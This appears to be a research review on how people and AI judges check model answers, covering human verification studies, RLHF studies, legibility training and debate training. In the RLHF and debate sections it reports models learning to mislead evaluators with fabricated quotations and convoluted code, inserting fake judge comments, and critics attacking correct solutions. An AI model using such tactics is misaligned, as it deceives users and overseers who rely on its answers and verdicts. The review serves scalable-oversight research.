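
### Twenty minutes of research for each answer

The participants in that experiment had nothing to check the model against. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, paid them $17.50 per question, and gave each of them 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Participants did the following for each one:

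1. They gave each option a probability.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and revised the probabilities.
3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and revised the probabilities again.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received six research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Ten other people did the same research without seeing anything from GPT-4.

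| What people had | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| Web search and GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| Web search, GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Accepting every answer from GPT-4 | 75% | – |

The research questions didn't help (p = 0.19). For the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

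The ten people without GPT-4 are too few to show whether its answers helped or hurt, since their true average could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers seems to have raised low scores and lowered high ones, bringing both closer to 75%. Among those who saw the answers but no research questions, scores varied by only 4 points. If everyone had had a 74% chance of being right on every question, luck alone would have produced a spread of about 6 points, so these participants must often have got the same questions right and the same questions wrong.

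People who combine a web search with a model's answer could in principle do much better than either alone. Suppose a person is right 73% of the time after searching, the model is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 38% of the questions. Someone who always knew which to believe would score 93%, and someone who tossed a coin at each disagreement would score 74%, the same as the participants did. The real upper limit is lower than 93% because some questions are hard for both, but the benefit of a second opinion still depends almost entirely on what the judge does when the two disagree.

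### How checking can make a wrong answer more convincing

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research. When the answer was wrong, their confidence rose less, but the average participant still trusted it more after spending 20 minutes checking it.

Some increase is reasonable in individual cases. Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and a search would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search turns up nothing, the probability that the answer is right becomes

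0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 79%

A careful judge's confidence should therefore rise slightly, to 79%, for four out of five wrong answers and fall to about zero for the fifth. Across all the wrong answers, it should average 0.8 × 79% = 63%, down from 75%. Any search that a judge interprets correctly should, on average, lower confidence in wrong answers. Since the participants' confidence rose, they probably gave too much weight to finding nothing wrong, or too little to the warning signs they found. However, the experiment included only 12 wrong answers, and the web may have been unusually misleading about those.

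Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. They suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in GPT-4's answer, even if that claim was irrelevant to the question.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 translated the sentence piece by piece, explained that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", and chose *klaku*.

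Only the difference between these two words can settle the question. Two of GPT-4's six research questions were about what the words mean. Two others were about whether the Lojban for "At the funeral, I" and "can only" was correct, but both options contain those phrases. GPT-4's answer will seem better supported to someone who looks up the phrases and finds that it was right about them, even though this doesn't help them choose between the options.

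Looking up a word also takes care. A screen recording shows one participant typing both words into a search engine and finding a dictionary entry that defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. A hurried reader might see "cries" and choose the wrong word for weeping at a funeral. Recchia and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4 was right on this question, so the example shows how people check an answer, not that they made a mistake.

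Participants' accounts fit this explanation. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found nothing that contradicted it and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another followed the research questions to see whether the findings matched GPT-4's answer, and they did.

The instructions may have made this worse. The first 67 participants had to spend any leftover time verifying specific claims in GPT-4's answer, which directed their attention to its reasoning and away from the case for the other option. The researchers dropped this rule for the other 39 and offered them $15 for each right answer, but these participants' confidence in wrong answers still rose after research.

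### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

A model's explanation can do harm even when the evidence is shown beside it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers, in five groups of 16, judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool others, and half were true. For each claim, ChatGPT read ten relevant Wikipedia passages and explained whether the claim was true. Its verdict was right 78% of the time.

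People judged claims correctly 59% of the time when they saw only the claim, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But the explanation no longer looks like the better tool when the claims are separated by whether ChatGPT was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
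|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| An explanation for each verdict | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people accepted its conclusion 65% of the time and did worse than with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said they found the explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, or trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

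People who resisted a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then named a place in Massachusetts where he died and a cemetery in New York where he was buried. A reader can catch this without knowing anything about Hughes. ChatGPT also wrote that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. He ranks fifth, but nothing in the sentence would make a reader suspect an error.

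Seeing an explanation for each possible verdict removed most of the harm, but also most of the benefit. People could no longer simply accept ChatGPT's verdict, and they became less accurate on the claims it had got right. The best kind of help therefore depends on how reliable the model is. If the rates in the table held for other models, the passages would help more than a single explanation when the model was right less than about 70% of the time. Above about 73%, people would be more accurate if they accepted every verdict than if they used either the passages or the explanation.

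Research with other AI tools has found similar results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI-written text. They relied too much on an AI's help when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reviews earlier work and also concludes that confidence scores and explanations often fail to make people trust a model the right amount.

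### When people add something to a better model

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but slightly worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

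When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the set-ups. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

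Two experiments from one research team are useful to compare because both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People were better than the AI at identifying birds and worse at spotting fake hotel reviews. The table lists both experiments alongside those on exam questions, stories, professional topics and Wikipedia claims.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over accepting the AI's answers |
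|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 |
| Exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | 57% | 66% | 75% | +10 |
| Timed stories (Bowman and colleagues) | 49% | 67% | 77% | +10 |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, with web research (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% | 75% | 74% | −1 |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, by conversation (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 75% | 71% | −4 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 |
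| Wikipedia claims, with an explanation (Si and colleagues) | 59% | 78% | 74% | −4 |

People's own accuracy doesn't fully predict the gain. On their own, participants were least accurate on the timed stories, yet they beat the model by ten points when checking its answers, probably because they could look for its quotations in the text. The gain seems to depend on whether people have a way to spot the model's mistakes, such as training in identifying birds, knowledge that the model lacks, or a text they can search.

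The average across all 106 experiments is less informative than this pattern because results varied widely, participants ranged from doctors to online workers, and nearly all of the AI systems were much weaker than current ones. Recchia and colleagues note that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

### Deference, confirmation bias and missing evidence

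A judge can accept a wrong answer for different reasons. Deference means accepting it because of who gave it, without weighing the evidence. One of Recchia and colleagues' participants, who couldn't follow a legal question, chose GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". For someone who can't tell which answer is right, deferring is the most accurate policy available. Confirmation bias means weighing the evidence, but unfairly. Sometimes the judge has no usable evidence, because the search didn't find any or the judge couldn't understand it. In that case, the judge would have been wrong even without seeing the model's answer.

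The experiment by Si and colleagues partly separates missing evidence from the other two causes. People who saw only the Wikipedia passages, and so couldn't defer to ChatGPT, were right 54% of the time on the claims it got wrong, hardly better than guessing. For almost a fifth of all the claims, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed, and people were less accurate on those. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, accuracy was 43% among people who also saw its explanation. The 11-point difference is the harm done by seeing a wrong answer, although with 16 people in each group it could be chance.

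The experiment doesn't show whether those 11 points came from deference or confirmation bias, because a participant who ignored the passages would have given the same verdict as one who read them looking for support. Recchia and colleagues' main experiment has a similar limitation, because everyone who saw GPT-4's answer saw it before searching. The rise in confidence after the search is hard to explain by deference alone, since participants had already seen GPT-4's answer, but missing evidence could have contributed to it. The ten people who searched without GPT-4 are the natural comparison, but their overall score of 73% doesn't show how they did on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. If they did much better on those than the people who saw GPT-4's answer, then seeing it misled the others, whereas equally poor scores would mean the evidence was probably too hard to find or understand.

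Changing when people see the model's answer can also help separate deference from confirmation bias. A person who defers will do so whether they see the answer before or after their own research, but confirmation bias toward that answer can only distort research done after seeing it. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did worse when they saw an AI's answer before trying the problem themselves. One participant in their own study found that asking for facts first helped to avoid being "primed into believing false answers".

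Recchia and colleagues point out that judges who can guess a model's answer may be biased towards it before they see it or start checking. For instance, someone asked to decide whether a generally competent model is safe can easily guess what the model would say about itself.

### Testing people against stronger models

In the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no public test with human judges and a leading model in which any method of supervision beat open consultancy. Their own experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The closest thing to a repeat with a newer model is a study by Xu and colleagues, who used GPT-5-mini and showed some participants its two most likely answers. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, seeing both answers made people more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully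 help when it was wrong.

A direct repeat would be difficult because strong models make so few mistakes. If the model were right 95% of the time, each participant would see only two or three wrong answers in 48 questions, and those might all be unusually hard. The researchers could add more wrong answers, but participants who noticed would trust the model less than people do in everyday use. If they kept the natural error rate, they would need several times as many judgments to measure the false acceptance rate equally well. The original experiment took about 1,700 hours of research and cost roughly $90,000, at 20 minutes and $17.50 per judgment.

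## Wrong answers from models trained to win approval

The models in Recchia and colleagues' experiments had not been trained on the verdicts of the people checking their answers. In RLHF, by contrast, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and training then steers the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including any kind of wrong answer that raters tend to approve.

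Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. Correctness is whether an output is right according to the answer key. Human approval is whether a person with limited time judges it right. The training reward is the score from the reward model or another automatic substitute for human approval. Developers want correctness, but it is too expensive to have careful experts check every output, and even hurried raters cost too much to use at every step of training.

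A model can sometimes raise its training reward without fooling anyone. One summarization model earned high scores for text that people could barely read and would reject if they saw it. Wen and colleagues studied the more dangerous case, in which the reward model has learned a weakness from the raters, so outputs that exploit the reward model will also persuade people.

A small calculation shows how a rare trick can take over. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Under the usual penalty, the highest-scoring strategy is to give each answer with a frequency proportional to

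(original frequency) × exp(reward / β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose that raters are good at telling ordinary right answers from ordinary wrong ones, but slightly prefer a wrong answer with an invented quotation to a right answer without one. Suppose also that the reward equals the share of raters who approve.

| Answer | Raters who approve | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
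|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 60% | 91% | 17% |
| Wrong, with no quotation | 40% | 38% | 1% | 0% |
| Wrong, with an invented quotation | 90% | 2% | 8% | 83% |
| Average approval | – | 65% | 80% | 88% |

Moderate training makes the model much more accurate, because it mostly removes the answers that raters can recognise as wrong. Stronger training then replaces right answers with answers that use the trick. Approval rises the whole time, so a developer who measured only approval would not see accuracy fall.

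Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward the model should have received. The false acceptance rate therefore matters more in training than overall accuracy suggests.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF has this effect on real people. For the reading task, they used QuALITY questions with two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A seven-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. They trained this model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on human judgments collected for Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

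For the programming task, a model of similar size wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of coding puzzles. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 per problem on average). The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, they saw that people typically checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest official tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63).

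Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers in the reading task, and ten engineering and computer science students judged programs in the programming task. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. During training, the researchers had dropped people who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. An "unsure" verdict counted as a rejection.

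| | Reading, reward from story judgments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The correctness of the model's answers barely changed. When the reward came from story judgments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than chance, even though they could read the passage. The false acceptance rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

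These figures also show which answers received the extra approval. Let w be the share of all outputs that were wrong and approved, and g the share that were right and approved. Then

approval = w + g

errors = w + (correct outputs − g)

If correctness stayed the same, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by half the sum of the rises in approval and errors. The share that were right and approved changed by half the rise in approval minus half the rise in errors. For programming, the share of wrong but approved programs rose by (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, and the share of right and approved programs did not change, so practically all of the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. In the Chatbot Arena set-up, approved wrong answers rose by 8.4 points and approved right answers by 1.0. With the other reading reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points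 and approved right answers fell by 4.8.

### How the wrong answers won

One reading question about open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, asks what would happen if funds were redirected. The right answer is that the publications could improve overall, and the wrong one is that publishers would have more money. The model chose the wrong answer both before and after RLHF, but gave different arguments for it.

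Before RLHF, the model's answer was that open access removes the need to charge readers, so publishers can spend the money they would have made from subscriptions. An attentive reader can see that publishers would no longer have that money. After RLHF, the answer included what looked like two quotations from the passage, with researchers' names, dates, and estimates that open access was worth $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Wen and colleagues identify this evidence as fabricated. Even if real, it would not have supported the answer, because a gain to a national economy need not go to publishers. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

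The model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The model had also contradicted itself, for example by starting to defend one option and ending with the other. After RLHF, it was better at picking real passages that seemed to support its wrong answers, and its arguments for them contradicted themselves less often. Si and colleagues had found that people mostly caught ChatGPT's wrong explanations by noticing such contradictions.

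The programs became harder to read after RLHF. Incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled chains of conditions, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests. For one problem, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, and evaluators found its mistake in a short, clearly separated function. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they accepted it.

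In another problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Evaluators easily noticed that the original program could look for a customer ahead of the first person in the queue. The program written after RLHF was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed all five tests an evaluator tried.

### Effort, luck and the choice of reward

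Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging answers written after RLHF as those written before it. On the reading tasks, they used the full three minutes for both. On programs, they spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% and 76% in the two reading set-ups and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people don't explain the results. The average rise was clearly significant for reading (p = 0.003 in both set-ups) but only just for programming (p = 0.049).

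In the most informative control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead of approval. The model became more accurate, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. Its explanations of its answers to reading questions were often unconvincing, which led evaluators to mark those answers "unsure". When judging programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. So the damage came mainly from rewarding approval rather than from the learning algorithm itself. But developers can reward correctness this way only when they already have an answer key.

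Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on programs written by the RLHF-trained model.

The judges in these experiments lacked time more than knowledge. They could read English or write Python, and with a few hours most of them could probably have found many of the mistakes. The experiments don't show how much further RLHF would mislead people who could not have understood the evidence. They also used small models from 2023, and the programming reward closely resembled the way the evaluators checked code. A model that learns to pass simple tests will do well with people who check its work by writing simple tests, and training with a reward model based on real ratings might have had a different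 result.

### The stories that were cut short

A more serious objection concerns the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither the model nor its reward model had enough information to get the answers right. During training, the model received only the first few hundred words of each story. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received none of the story and scored each argument from the question, the options and the argument itself.

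A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which left it almost nothing to improve except how persuasively it wrote.

They then fixed the set-up that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the gain. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or test the other reward for the reading task.

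*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and his co-authors. They wrote that widely used training software often cuts long inputs short, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. But their paper had presented the training as standard practice and had not mentioned either limitation.

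The critique doesn't undermine the human verdicts, since the evaluators had the story and still accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. But it means the reading results show what a model learns when its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A rater facing an argument in organic chemistry is in a similar position, but in that case the model may know the right answer, whereas here it usually had no way to find out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model that knows the truth would learn to argue against it.

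This objection applies less to the programming results. Training cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Training for solutions that people can check

One response is to train models to write answers in which mistakes are easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on grade-school maths problems and tested the results on people. Their training repeats the following steps:

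1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A much larger model writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. A fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes these new solutions, so it learns to resist the tricks that fooled the last one.

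The human judges were 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution and gave 15,983 verdicts. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

Training a model only for correctness may leave people with right answers they can't check, because it doesn't reward clear explanations. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for right final answers, it became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several different ways, and its text eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also found explanations unconvincing after training on correctness.

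With the verifier, the helpful solutions became more accurate from round to round, and people judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, people found them as easy to check as the original model's solutions, and far more of them were correct. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that developers might avoid some of this loss by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn the solution into a readable explanation.

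Errors in the sneaky solutions can be hard to spot. One solution calculates how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so arrives at four gallons when three would be enough. Everything after that follows correctly. In a pilot, people became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot had design flaws.

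The method needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the larger model. The contractors also knew enough maths to solve the problems themselves but lacked the time. Nobody has shown that solutions which satisfy a small verifier also help people who lack the relevant knowledge.

### Training against a critic

Debate might work without an answer key, because an opponent has a reason to expose mistakes that the judge would miss. The experiments that train models through debate have used only AI judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, for example, people judged the debates, but the debaters had not trained on the judges' verdicts.

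Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that went in its favour. In the other, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

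Without the critic, the model learnt to exploit the judge. It inserted fake comments that appeared to come from the judge or another participant, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. The critic closed about 45% of the gap, though the gap was only 4.7 points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

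The critic also learnt tactics for exploiting the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got no reward when the judge sided with the solution, so it learnt to attack correct solutions too. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. That weaker judge became more reliable when the model being criticised could reply.

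The model learnt to exploit the judge faster when the judge was shown two solutions and asked for the better one, as human raters often are in RLHF, than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Kenton and colleagues suggest that such exploits are so easy to learn because a judge's weaknesses are probably much the same from one question to the next, whereas each maths problem requires its own solution.

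*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with other models. Solutions became more accurate, and when the judge was weak, they improved more with a critic than without one. But the critic learnt to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last speech, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

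Solutions were able to keep improving while the judge got worse because this kind of training rewards each solution only relative to other attempts at the same problem. If a judge rejects 90% of right solutions and 97% of wrong ones, right solutions still earn more reward on average. But the judge's verdicts would be of little use to someone who wanted to know whether a particular solution was correct. These results come from one run of each version, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

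In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a simpler test, which used only ten coding questions. They had a model write up to 20 programs and kept the one most likely to win the judge's approval. With a lone judge, this raised the approval rate and lowered accuracy, but adding a critic removed the effect.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic would help more if it were rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. This critic improved only slowly, although another that they trained with the answer key to classify solutions as right or wrong learnt to do so well. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. So a critic that can recognise a mistake may still struggle to convince a weaker judge of it.

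## What laypeople go by when they rate medical, legal and programming answers

Outside the laboratory, people who ask a chatbot about a rash, a parking ticket or a program that crashes usually get one answer, not two to choose between. It runs to several paragraphs, and some of its claims may be right and others wrong. Researchers who study how people judge these answers measure accuracy, preference or trust. To measure accuracy, they ask people whether an answer is correct and compare their verdicts with an answer key. To measure preference, they ask how good an answer is or which of two people like better. To measure trust, they ask how far people believe an answer or would act on it. Only a study of accuracy can show by itself that people were wrong, since a patient who prefers a chatbot's answer to a doctor's has made no mistake if the chatbot's answer is better.

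### Programmers who could run the code

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) measured both accuracy and preference. They gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They checked each reply against the accepted human answer and other documentation, and found mistakes in 52%. Few of the mistakes in the code would show up at a glance, since only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer flags immediately. Most were errors of logic, or calls to functions that did not exist or did something else.

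Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones on up to eight questions. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. Participants could run the code and search the web, but couldn't open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly two minutes per answer. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time.

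Participants still tended to favor the more accurate source. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.2). But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT got five of the eight questions wrong, so that figure would have been 62.5% if correctness had no bearing on their preferences. If participants rated all eight questions about equally often, they preferred ChatGPT's answer on about 43% of the questions it got wrong and 21% of those it got right. With only 56 comparisons, this difference may be due to chance, but the data don't show that people preferred ChatGPT's answers because they were correct.

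Seven of the twelve participants said afterwards that logical, thorough and readable explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors. Participants identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so many of them probably accepted mistakes in text they knew a machine had written. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used 13% more words that convey confidence and influence, while the human programmers warned more often about side effects.

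*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which participants were even worse at detecting errors. In it, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true when a program runs (for example, that a sorted list is as long as the original). They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Because an assertion is a single line of code, polished prose can't be the only thing that misled them. Poor explanations lowered their accuracy (p = 0.037) and raised their confidence (p = 0.005).

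### Patients' questions, answered by doctors and by GPT-3

Laypeople usually can't test a medical answer by running it, as they can with code. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They then showed 96 laypeople ten answers each without saying who had written them.

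| Laypeople's ratings | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The first row comes closest to measuring accuracy, and the next three measure trust and satisfaction. If every high-accuracy answer were valid and every low-accuracy answer invalid, people who saw equal numbers of each would have judged (95 + 13) / 2 = 54% of them correctly. People were about as willing to follow the advice in a low-accuracy answer as in a doctor's, with no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.094).

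However, an answer could count as low-accuracy without any physician calling it inaccurate. Each "yes" earned three points, each "maybe" two and each "no" one, and the low-accuracy group included every answer with nine points or fewer out of twelve, such as one with one "yes" and three "maybes". The physicians also knew they were rating AI. When three of them also rated the doctors' answers, they scored GPT-3's lower for accuracy. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, saw no significant difference (p = 0.23). The study is good evidence that laypeople hardly notice what makes a physician doubt an answer, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to prefer GPT-3's answers to the doctors'.

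Ease of reading probably explains part of that preference. Laypeople understood GPT-3's answers better, and some of the doctors' replies were hasty and full of typing errors. Length can't explain it, because all three groups of answers averaged 40 to 47 words. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drain. GPT-3 wrote that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". Its answer is easy to follow and sounds careful, but a reader who has never heard of the condition can't tell that it leaves out the cause.

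Other research also suggests that people can have good reasons to prefer a chatbot. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, raters often found AI answers more complete and helpful than physicians' answers. Clinicians who checked the AI answers found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, online participants rated chatbot answers higher for quality, trust and empathy. The chatbot's answers contained more validation, encouragement to follow up and medical information, and seemed less hurried. Patients can recognize these merits without medical training.

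People's ratings also depend on who they think wrote the answer. Participants in the empathy study gave their highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers that they believed a physician had written. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), 76% of participants said they would rather take mental health questions to a human therapist. A preference between two unlabelled answers therefore doesn't show whom people would consult.

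### The same answers in front of laypeople and experts

Comparing laypeople's and experts' ratings of the same answers can show which faults laypeople miss. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions like those a patient might ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when those were more accurate. Both of these patterns are tentative because the study had so few raters.

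*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compares expert and lay ratings of advice about technology-facilitated abuse, such as a partner tracking someone's phone. Experts rated 22 of the answers as perfect. Participants rated how confident they would feel following each answer and how difficult they would find it, and their ratings did not differ significantly between perfect and imperfect answers. These questions measure trust and ease of use, so people could have answered them sensibly without noticing that anything was missing. Omissions are common. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), physicians wrote marking schemes for the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its medical search results. Omissions, rather than false statements, accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the summaries lost.

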